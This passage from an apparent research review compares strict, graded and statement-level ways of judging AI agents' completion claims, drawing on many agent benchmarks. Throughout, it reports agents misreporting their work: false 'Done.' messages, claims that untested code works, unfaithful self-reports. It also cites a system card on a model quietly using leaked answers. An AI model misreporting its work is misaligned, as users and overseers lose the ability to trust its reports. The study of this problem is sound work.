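Both studies rely on a verdict for the whole run, so they cannot show how much work an agent had done when it made a false claim. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a task from the kind of environment that Advani used. The agent has to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. In one attempt, the agent only reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. In another, it moves the wake-up alarm and turns off the gym alarm but leaves the work alarm on. Both attempts get an outcome of 0. If the agent had also declared completion in the second attempt, Advani's method would have counted both claims the same way.

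AppWorld's tests would let an evaluator separate them. Each test checks a particular fact about the apps, and Ma, Zhu and colleagues calculate progress as the fraction that pass. They leave out tests that pass before the agent has done anything, since these would give an idle agent partial credit. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the fraction of AppWorld tests passed as the training reward, but requires all of them to pass in evaluation.

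However, the published results for the runs Advani studied show only whether each whole task passed or failed. The same is true of Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* dataset, which is drawn from the experiment files behind the benchmark's public leaderboard. Sorting Advani's 1,425 false successes by how much progress the agent made would require the result of each test, or saved final states on which to rerun the tests.

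Some indirect evidence suggests that many of these agents had done very little. The sequences that best predicted a false success consisted mostly of calls that read information, such as payment cards or liked songs, and included none that changed anything before the agent reported success. An agent that changed nothing probably passed few of the tests that mattered. But these sequences distinguished false successes from other runs, so they do not show what share of the 1,425 were like this.

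The tau2-bench labels have a related weakness, because the words "has been" are enough to match the list of completion phrases. Suppose a customer asks for a new flight and a refund, and the agent changes the flight, forgets the refund and writes "Your flight has been changed." The sentence is true, but the run failed, so the method labels it a false success. This is probably uncommon, since a human annotator who saw the full runs confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels, but the annotator checked whether the message claimed success, not how much of the claim was right.

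### When the verifier is wrong

One objection is that a failed test does not always mean unfinished work. Verifiers contain errors, and some check for requirements the agent was never told about. Shi and colleagues found many such cases while selecting tasks for Harbor-Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks. In one software task, most agents passed 162 of 168 tests, and the other six required a data format that the task description never mentioned. In several document-analysis tasks, all 16 combinations of model and agent software reached the same answer, which the benchmark marked wrong but inspection showed to be right. Human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken.

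Defenders of the strict rule can reply that this is a reason to fix the verifier. "Done" covers only what the user asked for or clearly implied. Shi and colleagues apply this standard to their own tasks by requiring every test to trace back to the instruction or to something the agent could find in its environment. Evaluators can also re-run the grader to rule out some of its errors.

The reply successfully defends the definition, but the objection still counts against the published rates. A strict rule is unusually sensitive to mistakes in the tests. The agents that passed 162 of 168 would have a fractional progress of 0.96, but their completion claims would be false. If a verifier has 50 tests and each wrongly fails correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 39% of perfect runs will fail. False-claim rates are also usually calculated as shares of failed runs, which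 include the correct runs that the verifier wrongly failed. These errors are hard to remove by hand. Shi and colleagues asked annotators to identify cases in which the verifier had enforced an unstated requirement, but the annotators' agreement was too low for the category to be usable.

### When the omission is small

The other common objection is that the rule treats a trivial omission like a total failure. This matters more as agents improve, because more of their failures are close to success. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a set of 47 game-development tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 93.2% of the checks in one main group, but met every requirement on only 55.3% of the tasks. On Harbor-Index, Shi and colleagues counted 361 near misses and 445 fundamentally wrong answers, excluding runs that timed out. A strict rule would label a completion claim false in either group.

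The best reply is that calling a claim "false" is a judgment about its truth, not about how much harm it does. A customer who is missing a receipt has lost less than one who is missing a refund, but both were told something untrue if the agent said that everything was finished. Under this rule, evaluators can still record the partial score next to the claim, but they often don't. When a false-claim rate is published alone, readers can't tell whether the agents were careless or nearly successful.

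Defenders can add that the rule is easy to follow. An agent that knows about a small omission can avoid a false claim by mentioning it, since its report then doesn't claim completion. This helps less when the agent has overlooked something and honestly believes it has finished. Its claim is still false on the strict view, but calling it false does not accuse the agent of lying.

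## The view that closeness to completion should count

Under a strict rule, the budget agent's "Done." is as false at a score of 0.7 as at 0.1. People who favor graded scores think the difference between 0.7 and 0.1 matters a great deal to the user. But their published arguments are about the agent's work, and the researchers who designed these scores have not proposed applying those arguments to what the agent wrote about its work.

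### Credit for unfinished work

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, put the argument simply. On a two-hour task, an agent that completes 8 of 10 subtasks is "meaningfully better" than one that completes 1, but pass-or-fail scoring gives both a 0. They propose the Graceful Degradation Score (GDS) instead. Testers divide each task into three to six subtasks and give each one a weight for how critical it is, so that the weights add up to 1. The score is:

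GDS = Σᵢ wᵢ × (1 if the agent completed subtask i correctly, otherwise 0)

This is fractional progress with weights instead of points, so the budget run scores 0.7 again. In one of the study's tasks, a program that lists customer orders is slow because it queries the database separately for every order. An agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the supplied tests.

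Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the simpler of their two agent setups, the averages were:

| Time a person would need | Average GDS | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 0.81 | 76% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 0.66 | 60% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0.61 | 51% |
| More than 2 hours | 0.59 | 53% |

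They conclude that the gap between the two measures widens on long tasks, where pass-or-fail scoring hides more progress. The gap grows from 0.05 on the shortest tasks to 0.10 on tasks of up to two hours, but shrinks to 0.06 on the longest. It is also small. If a fully completed run scores 1, the failed runs must have averaged only about 0.13 to 0.21, so the typical failed run in this study completed much closer to 1 subtask in 10 than 8 in 10.

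The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average GDS fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent. The study tested only open models, and the strongest closed models would probably have done better.

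### When almost no run is perfect

The case for graded scores is stronger on tasks that agents rarely finish. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit. Ten models finished none of them. Pass-or-fail scoring would rank these ten equally, although Kimi K2.6 had an average partial score of 0.25 and Grok 4.20 had 0.10. Across all models, 62.8% of runs scored between 0.05 and 0.95.

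*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, has similar results. The best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. None of the models compared by task length completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

On such tasks, a strict rule for claims also stops distinguishing between agents. If a model never fully completes a task, all its completion claims are false, so its false-claim rate (as a share of its claims) is 100% however close it came. In the tests by Li, Li and colleagues, agents stopped on their own in 124 runs that scored below 0.95. At most 50 runs reached 0.95, so at least 71% of the runs that agents chose to end were unfinished. The average score when an agent stopped too early ranged from 0.11 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code, a difference that a strict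 rule would not reflect.

The strict rule would still distinguish an agent that often stops too early from one that keeps working until the time limit, if false claims are counted as a share of all runs. About 79% of the unfinished runs ended because time ran out, and these contain no completion claim.

Li, Li and colleagues come nearest to treating claims by degree, but they use the term "false finish" only for runs in which the agent stopped with a score of 0.75 or above. Only 14 of the 124 qualify. They argue that in these runs the agent had done most of the task and wrongly judged it complete, whereas Kimi K2.6 was abandoning tasks with most of the work left. They infer this from the scores, not from the final messages. An agent that stopped at 0.11 might have admitted that it was giving up or might have written "Done.", and how serious the error is depends on which it did.

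### Near misses in ClawForge

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares full completion with partial scores on tasks that someone has already begun. Its 362 office tasks involve calendars, email, files and task boards, which the agent operates by typing commands. Some existing entries are correct and others are out of date. The partial score is a weighted average of the checks. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that a fully completed task scores 1.

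| Model | Full completion | Average partial score | Implied average on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 0.787 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.3% | 0.747 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 0.808 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6% | 0.824 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 39.5% | 0.807 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 0.788 | 0.65 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.9% | 0.740 | 0.60 |

The two scores rank the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on full completion and fifth on partial credit, while GPT-5.3-Codex comes fourth on full completion and first on partial credit. Lai and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure chance variation, so the order of neighboring models is unreliable.

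Lai and colleagues say that partial credit separates near misses from early breakdowns, and that many failures are near misses. The averages on failed tasks are consistent with this, but a mixture of runs at 0.9 and runs at 0.3 could produce the same averages. They also describe "hallucinated completion", in which an agent stops after a partial repair as if it had finished. They don't count the runs that fit each pattern, so the published results don't show how many failures came close to completion.

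An agent can also earn some of the credit without doing any work. In one task, the agent has to add a missing calendar event and update a file without disturbing the rest. Two of the checks, that an existing entry on the task board is still there and that the agent has created no duplicate, would pass if the agent did nothing. A run that stops early can therefore look closer to completion than it was.

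Models with the same partial score can also differ in how often they finish a task. On tasks that required repairing out-of-date entries, o3 and GPT-5.3-Codex had the same average partial score, 0.68, but o3 fully completed 33.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex only 13.0%. Someone who needs the repair finished would prefer o3.

### A severity rule for claims

The further step is to grade the claim by the work that is missing. A natural rule, for any run that ends with a completion claim, is:

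severity = 1 − GDS = the total weight of the subtasks the agent did not complete

The budget agent that wrote "Done." without the approval gets a severity of 0.3. An agent that wrote the same word after getting only the first colleague's figures gets 0.9, because it earned 1 point out of 10.

The rationale for the rule is that a nearly true claim misleads less. At a score of 0.7, someone who believes "Done." is right about four of the five parts of the job, compared with one part at 0.1. The user also seems to have less to repair at 0.7. Both claims can still count as false under the rule, as they do on the strict view, because the rule grades how serious the falsehood is. Treating a minor enough falsehood as no falsehood at all would require a pass mark, which the rule does not supply.

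### Whether nearly finished work is cheap to repair

People do use imperfect work. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports that, across 627 tasks, people or agents substantively revised 56.5% of the main AI outputs, but 95.9% ended up in the final product in some form. In these cases, however, someone had usually looked at the output and asked for changes.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this saving in a mathematical model of a worker who hands tasks to an AI system. After detecting an error, the worker incurs a cost of κ × C, where C is the cost of doing the whole task and κ ranges from 0 to 1. If part of the AI's work is reusable, κ is below 1. The saving applies only to errors the worker detects, and a false "Done." makes detection less likely.

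In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 pieces of unfinished work, most of them software changes, that AI agents had submitted as complete. They gave this work to five other agents with the original request and no warning that anything was wrong. Each agent also attempted the same tasks from scratch.

On the software tasks, the median piece of inherited work already passed 98.4% of the tests. But all five agents succeeded less often with inherited work than when they started from scratch, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate fell from 72.2% to 20.0%. In 58.9% to 88.2% of failures on inherited work, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the agents passed most of those tests when they started from scratch. In one run, Gemini inspected the inherited code, ran the software's own tests, which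 all passed, and submitted the code unchanged with the final message "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

If every test had the same weight, a completion claim on the median piece of work would have a severity of 0.016, which is a poor guide to the harm the claim did. The percentage of tests passed somewhat overstates progress, because some tests passed before the first agent began. Li, Liu and colleagues also note that a single failing test may require substantial further work. The result shows that the saving from nearly finished work can disappear when the next worker assumes the job is done. It does not show that such work is generally worse than none, because people might check inherited work more carefully than these agents did.

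A failure can also be hard to repair even when the agent knows about it. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents built software in stages as users added requests. When a stage failed its checks and the agent received an explicit report of the failure, it got everything right within the two revisions allowed 15.4% of the time.

### Missing points and lost value

A more basic objection is that the testers choose the weights, which may not reflect the user's losses. In the slow-database task, an agent could find the cause and reduce the number of queries, but leave the program returning wrong data and failing the tests. Its GDS would be 0.60, so a completion claim would have a severity of only 0.40. Yet the user would have been better off with the original program, which was slow but correct.

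Finished parts of a task can also do harm on their own. One of the tasks used by Lai and colleagues requires the agent to retire an out-of-date entry for a product release in Seattle, create the correct one and add a calendar event. A common failure is to create the new entry but leave the old one in place, so the team has two conflicting instructions. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) describes a related danger in AppWorld, where a single block of code can fill a shopping cart, create an address and place an order. If the block fails halfway, some of these changes have already taken effect. In 70.6% of such cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same changes again. The fraction of work completed does not reflect such duplicates unless a separate check looks for them.

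An important omission can also be easy to repair. In one of the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main repository, but the user's pull request (a proposal to merge changes) tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy, so none of the work had reached it. This was a serious omission, but fixing it may have taken a single command. Whoever designs a severity score has to choose whether it measures importance or the effort of repair.

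The missing part may also be the hardest. Khanal and colleagues order their subtasks from simplest to hardest, so an agent that completes most of them has usually left the most difficult part undone. *OSWorld 2.0* provides similar evidence. GPT-5.5 reached an average partial score of 49.5% by writing about 37,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as much and reached 54.2%. Most of the partial credit took relatively few tokens, and much of the extra effort went into completing partly finished tasks. A severity of 0.3 can therefore represent much more than 30% of the work.

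Defenders can reply that these are faults in the weights, and testers can give critical steps more weight or make them mandatory, as some benchmarks already do. In *Bank-World*, the main decision and the required actions together make up 50% to 60% of the score on tasks with a single request. If the testers of the budget task raised the approval's weight to 0.6, the agent's "Done." would have a severity of 0.6. If they made the approval mandatory, the agent's GDS would be 0 and the severity would be 1.

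This answers the objection about critical steps, but it also brings the graded rule closer to the strict one. If every step is mandatory, the two rules give the same result for every claim. They differ most on tasks whose parts are useful separately, such as the search for furniture. Even there, the right weights depend on the user, while a benchmark has only one set of weights. The director's approval is essential to someone who has to send the budget to a bank that afternoon, but nearly irrelevant to someone who wants the figures for a first draft.

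## The view that a claim should be judged by what it says

How serious the budget agent's "Done." is depends on how much the approval matters, which varies from user to user. People who take the third view leave this judgment to the user. They reach a verdict by splitting the agent's final message into checkable statements and comparing each one with the record of the run, without using the score.

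By this standard, "The spreadsheet is saved; approval is pending" is a true report from an agent that scored 0.7. Suppose another agent passes all five checkpoints and ends with "Done. I tested the formulas and they work," although it never tested any formula. Its fractional progress is 1 and its completion claim is true, but its user may skip testing the formulas because of the false claim about testing.

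### Why the wording matters

A user who reads that approval is pending knows what to do next, whether the testers gave the approval 3 points or 6. The testers don't have to guess how much that user cares about the approval.

An agent can also usually follow this rule. It normally has a record of its own actions and can avoid claiming more than that record supports, even when it doesn't know what the verifier will test.

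False statements can also do harm when the work itself is sound. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent created four files describing pending tasks and reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The wrong number was also in a project file, where the next developer or agent would probably have trusted it.

After a user challenged such a claim, the median case took three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time to clear up, and some took far longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. Some of that time and annoyance came from repairing the software rather than from the inaccurate reports.

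### Unfaithful reports in real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues collected their cases from SWE-chat, a set of conversations between developers and coding agents working on public software projects. They started from 1,221 passages that earlier researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims.

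The researchers compared each claim with the user's request and the agent's records. They used later checks only if these concerned the same object in the same state, since a test that fails on Tuesday's version is little evidence about Monday's. The records were not enough to judge 56 claims. Two of the researchers independently sorted the other 339 into categories, and some claims fit more than one.

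| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating task success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place," when some controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreporting observations | 45 (13.3%) | "All clean," based on output that showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A suspected cause of missing sound, presented as established |
| Misattributing evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix "already on that PR," when the pull request had merged before the fix existed |

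The largest category has three parts. In 110 claims, the agent said or implied that it had covered everything, but a required part was missing. In 71, the software did not behave as promised under some condition that the promise covered. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of something further. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in and assured the user that it "should start normally," but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

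One of the 110 is the "Done." from the agent that uploaded its work to the wrong branch. The agent could truthfully have reported the merge, the passing tests and the upload. The user questioned the report because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent checked the pull request's settings and tried uploading under a different branch name, but neither step helped. It then found the right repository, uploaded the merge there and confirmed that the conflicts had gone. The last upload was a small job, but finding where to send it took several attempts. If the agent had named the repository in its report, its work would have been no better, but the user could have spotted the mistake immediately.

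These percentages describe errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so they probably overrepresent errors that are easy to notice. They can also include true claims, because Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if it goes further than the records support, even if the records don't contradict it.

Their random sample of 435 reports gives a better idea of how common the problem is. Of the 162 reports with at least one unfaithful claim, 100 had two or more. They could judge whether 2,356 claims were faithful in the 409 reports they used to test an automatic detector. The detector's published results imply that about 480 of these claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. Most statements in the reports were therefore accurate, which a single verdict on each report would not show.

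### Completion reports on products that failed

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked final reports on much weaker work. They had coding agents build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, from written requirements. The coding agents could test their work on a few example cases, and the researchers then tested it on hidden cases that covered more of the requirements. Five models each attempted ten tasks that started from scratch and five that required improving a working agent's score.

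The researchers compared each final report with the builder's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. They counted a report as unsupported only if these records contradicted it. Failing the hidden cases did not by itself make a report unsupported, because a builder can accurately describe its own tests and still deliver something that fails others.

| | Built from nothing | Improved an existing agent | Both |
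|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in total | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Runs that ended with a written report | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Reports that called the work complete | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Of those, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Reports that admitted unfinished or failed work | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Of those, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All nine unsupported reports were among the 40 that claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If the nine had been spread at random across all 61 reports, the chance of all nine being completion reports would have been less than 2%. However, the same five models wrote all the reports, so the 61 are not fully independent. An agent that admits failure also tends to make fewer ambitious claims, so its report contains less that the records could contradict.

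Four of the six unsupported reports on new products claimed that code worked when its final version had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, and said that all citations resolved. In the previous round's feedback, both example cases had scored 5 out of 100, with no matching citations.

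A third example shows why an evaluator needs the delivered files as well as the record of actions. GPT-5.5 made several improvements to a program in the fourth round of its work and described them in its final report. But the benchmark automatically delivers the version that scores best on the example cases. That version came from the third round, so the user would not have received any of the improvements.

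The choice of rule makes a large difference. The 50 products built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases, and the best scored 66.7. Under a strict rule, all 23 completion claims about them would therefore be false, whereas Wang and colleagues found only 6 unsupported. Some builders had good reason to feel confident, since 11 of the 50 runs ended with a score of at least 90 on the example cases, but those 11 products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

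A user who receives a "complete" product that scores 9.9 will not care much that the builder had grounds for its claim. Supporters of the third view can reply that the claim was an honest mistake and that the score already reflects the failure. Or they can say that "complete" refers to the whole requirement, which the builder had in writing, so success on two examples does not support the claim. The second answer is closer to the standard of Yang and colleagues, who also count claims that go further than the evidence. It seems better, because the user asked for a product that met the requirement, not one that passed two examples. It would also make some of the other 17 claims unfaithful, though the published counts do not show how many.

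### What Anthropic reports about its models

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Its automated audit of the model's behavior includes false completion claims. According to the summary of findings, the model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than earlier models. The summary gives no rate, so this result cannot be compared with the 9 unsupported reports among 40 in AgentSWE.

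Anthropic lists other kinds of dishonesty separately, and not all of them improved. When instructed to assert something it knows is false, the model complies more often than other recent Claude models if it judges the harm to be low. It also sometimes uses answers that have leaked into its coding environment without telling the user. It does this about as often as most earlier models but much less often than Claude Opus 5. The completion claim and the rest of the final report may then be true, but the user does not learn where the solution came from.

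Digital Applied (2026), a company blog post about the card for the earlier Claude Fable 5, cites a "dishonest-summary rate" of 4.6% for code summaries, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Like the third view, this measure evaluates the agent's description of its work as well as the work itself.

According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model sometimes stops early on long tasks and ends with a list of what remains or an offer to continue, particularly when developers set it to use less effort. Anthropic treats this as a fault and suggests instructing the model to keep going. Supporters of the third view would agree that the agent should have done more work but would find nothing wrong with an accurate list of what remains.

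A convincing report can still mislead an experienced reader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) looked through runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations at first made the grader seem wrong, but on closer inspection, the numbers the model gave for its solutions differed from those in its code. peralice calls the findings very tentative, but the example illustrates why a claim has to be compared with the work.

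### Three messages about one budget

The three views lead to these rulings on three possible final messages from the budget run, which lacks only the finance director's approval:

| Final message | Strict view | Graded view | Judged by what it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" | False | Severity 0.3 | False, because the user asked for an approval that the agent did not get |
| "Everything is saved and ready for approval" | Not a completion claim, unless "everything" means the whole task | No severity, or 0.3 on that reading | True if the director has yet to see the budget, misleading if the director has rejected it |
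| "Four of five steps done; approval still missing" | Not a completion claim | No severity | True |

The first message is wrong under all three views, although only mildly so under the graded view, and the last is acceptable under all of them. The second message is harder to judge. If the agent has not yet contacted the director, the message is accurate, though it would be clearer if it said so. If the director has read the budget and turned it down, the same words leave out the most important thing that happened. The score is 0.7 in both cases because the approval checkpoint fails.

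The difference between the views grows if the agent did less. Suppose it got only the first colleague's figures, for a score of 0.1, and then wrote "Everything is saved and ready for approval." No spreadsheet exists, so the message is false. But the agent has not said that the whole task is finished, so on a literal reading the strict rule does not apply, and neither does the severity formula, which covers only completion claims. Someone who checks the statements would catch the falsehood at once.

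### The cost of checking every statement

To apply the strict rule, an evaluator needs one verdict on the task and has to decide whether the message claims completion. Advani used phrase lists to automate the second step for 1,730 runs. To judge each claim by what it says, the evaluator has to find the relevant part of the record for every claim, and the reports in the detector test contained about six decidable claims each. Yang and colleagues had one researcher label the claims and another verify the labels.

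A model can do some of this work. Their detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and a guide to the categories above, found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given only a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector caught one agent's false claim that a page loaded more entries as the user scrolled, when the user actually had to press a button. The simpler method missed it. But the detector also rejected a claim that installing some software had created a certain file, because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. The researchers accepted that claim, since the installation normally creates the file. The same team wrote the categories, the labels and the detector, so the detector may do less well against other people's labels.

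Vague wording causes disagreements that better records would not resolve. "Should start normally" is a hedged prediction that a reasonable reader could excuse. Yang and colleagues counted it as unfaithful because the agent had also assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. When two of them sorted the claims independently, their average agreement across the subtypes was 0.757 out of 1. That is good agreement, but users had disputed these claims and agents had already admitted they were wrong. Readers would probably disagree more about words such as "ready" and "in place" in an ordinary report.

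Evaluators also have to agree on how much evidence a claim needs. About 15% of final reports in AgentSWE were unsupported, compared with 37% in SWE-chat. The tasks and models differed, and Wang and colleagues, unlike Yang and colleagues, required a contradiction to count a report as unsupported. These figures therefore don't show that the AgentSWE builders were more honest.

The most awkward problem with this view is that an agent can avoid false statements by making hardly any. "I worked on the budget" is true at almost any score and gives the user almost no information. In AgentSWE, 14 of the 75 runs in the table had no final report, so none of them could be counted as having an unsupported one.

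Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages agents to leave things out. They propose giving evaluators three reports on the same work, one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately, and one that hedges too much. The task score should be the same for all three, but the reporting score should be different for each. In one of their cases, an agent said that it had added a tooltip in seven places, but one of them, a button on a chart, did not have it. An accurate correction would keep the claim for the other six places and say that the button lacks the tooltip. Withdrawing the whole claim would avoid the falsehood but also hide real work. They have not yet tested the proposal.

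To penalize omissions, an evaluator needs to know what the message should have mentioned. "The spreadsheet is saved" is a true and complete report if the user asked only for a saved spreadsheet, but it omits the main unfinished step if the user also asked for the director's approval. An evaluator can distinguish these cases only with a list of what the user requested, which is much the same list that the testers turned into checkpoints. Judging claims under the third view therefore still requires the checkpoints, though not the points.

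## Where the pass mark is set and how many false claims depend on it

Using scores to sort completion claims into true and false requires a pass mark, the score at or above which a run counts as a success. The budget agent's "Done." counts as true with a pass mark of 0.7 but false with one of 0.8. Testers choose pass marks to measure how often agents succeed, but the choice also determines how many of the agents' claims count as false. In one detailed study, more than half of the serious cases depend on the pass mark.

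### Perfect scores

The simplest pass mark is a perfect score. A run in *OSWorld 2.0* is complete only if it meets every checkpoint. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard page also defines a pass as strict success. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for professional tasks developed with more than 250 industry experts, such as simulating how plastic fills a mold. It reports both the share of tasks on which each agent earned full credit and an average score that includes partial credit. On the easiest of three tiers, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7 out of 100 but earned full credit on only 38.1% of the tasks. On the hardest tier, it averaged 11.2 and fully completed no tasks, so any completion claim it made there was false under this rule.

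The rule is common. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested in *AgentTime* whether agents can work for a requested length of time, using tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. They listed how each benchmark scores a run and what it counts as a success.

| Kind of score | Benchmarks | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, AppWorld, Terminal-Bench 4.0, CORE-Bench v1.1, DeepSWE v1.1 | A correct answer, or a pass on every required test |
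| Partial credit, with a success rule | OSWorld 2.0, ProgramBench, Agents' Last Exam, TUA-Bench, AssistantBench | Full credit (for AssistantBench, an exact match with the reference answer) |
| Graded score on a fixed scale, no success rule | PPTArena, WildClawBench, PaperBench, PostTrainBench v1.1, METR's public tasks | Not defined |
| Score with no common scale, no success rule | ALE-Bench, YC-Bench | Not defined |

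Eleven of the 18 benchmarks have a success rule. Six of these give only a pass or a fail, and the other five give partial credit but require full credit for a success. None of the 18 has an official pass mark below full credit. ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from scratch, comes closest, because it has a second category, "near-resolved", for runs that pass at least 95% of the hidden tests.

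What a perfect score means depends on what the testers require. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, a number is correct if it falls within a 95% prediction interval, so the individual check allows some error. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set of 480 tasks, missing any one criterion makes the task incomplete. *APEX-Agents* separately reports the average share of criteria met, which it describes as more informative for training.

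*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 demanding software-engineering tasks, uses a more selective rule, under which an attempt passes if it meets every criterion that the testers marked as "crux" or "critical". Other criteria, even "major" ones, never block a pass, so a run can succeed with noticeable faults and a partial score well below 1. But one confident claim that the work doesn't support can fail a critical criterion, and so fail an otherwise strong attempt. The designers compare this to a colleague's report in which one overstated claim makes the reviewer doubt the rest. Most benchmarks leave the agent's message out of the score, but in *sudo L7* an overclaim lowers the score of the work itself.

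When a pass requires a perfect mark, many runs that did most of the work count as failures. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, each agent's share of criteria met was 21.7 to 35.9 percentage points higher than its share of tasks passed. The strongest agents met about 65% of the criteria on the tasks they failed, and the weakest about 52%.

### Marks below a perfect score

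Some testers set the pass mark slightly below 1. Li and colleagues report pass rates on their long command-line tasks at marks of 0.9, 0.95 and 1. At 0.95, the best model, Grok 4.5, completed 13 of 46 tasks. At 1, most models completed none. A completion claim on a run that scored 0.96 is therefore true under their main pass mark but false under the strictest one.

*EverydayBench* (2026) sets the pass mark at 85% for ordinary digital work, such as documents and other deliverables, and requires every score component to be at least 3. It also tests marks from 75% to 95%, and the ranking of the 23 agent configurations becomes noticeably less stable only at 95%. This is a sensible check for a leaderboard, but it is little help in judging how the mark affects false claims. If a higher mark cut every agent's pass rate by a third, the ranking would stay the same, but more completion claims would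 be false.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has based pass marks on human performance. Its 2025 work on time horizons estimated how long a task an agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. This required turning graded scores into successes and failures. For HCAST, a set of software tasks, METR used as the pass mark the target score given to the people who did the tasks for comparison. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

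A human standard makes sense for open-ended research, where nobody can say what a complete result would be. But an agent that says "Done." after reaching that mark has done about as well as a person, which may or may not be what its user asked for. Unless everyone scored the same, some of the people whose results went into the average fell below it, and the rule would count their claims as false too if they had said they were finished.

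Testers can also build a target into the score. In Cowthello, a game in METR's public tasks, the score is the agent's lowest win rate against three bots, divided by 0.7 and capped at 1. An agent whose lowest win rate is 70% gets the same score as one whose lowest is 90%. Someone who sees only the score of 1 could easily miss that the testers set a pass mark.

### Score bands

Sun and colleagues also label individual runs as pass, partial or fail. They publish five examples from Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. The three runs labeled partial scored 0.476, 0.4285 and 0.333, and the two labeled fail scored 0. A pass requires a score of 1, but Sun and colleagues don't say what score separates partial from fail, so a run scoring 0.1 could get either label.

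The examples show that a score band is a poor guide to what an agent may truthfully say. In the run that scored 0.476, the agent had to run a mold simulation and report values from it. It filled in the required file but estimated some of the values. In one of the runs that scored 0, the agent had to turn a recording into an orchestral score. It found the right project and exported the music as a MIDI file, but it did not demonstrably deliver the printed score or the screenshot. The grader's gate, a check that sets the whole score to 0 if it fails, requires all three files. If both agents had claimed to be finished, a rule that exempted partial runs would have excused the agent that estimated values but not the one with missing files.

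### No pass mark

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use no pass mark for seven of the benchmarks in their collection because the designers had not defined one. They also point out that a mark set now would be chosen after the grades were known, which is a good reason not to add one. They were asking whether agents do better with more time, so they only had to compare an agent's scores on the same task.

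Some of these benchmarks have no pass mark, so the score cannot show that a bare claim of completion is false. YC-Bench gives the agent a simulated company with $200,000 and scores it on the money left at the end. By that score, an agent that writes "Done." has not made a false claim, whether it finishes with $1 million or $150,000. Only more specific statements, such as a claim to have made a profit, can be wrong, so an evaluator has to check those.

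### Re-running the grader

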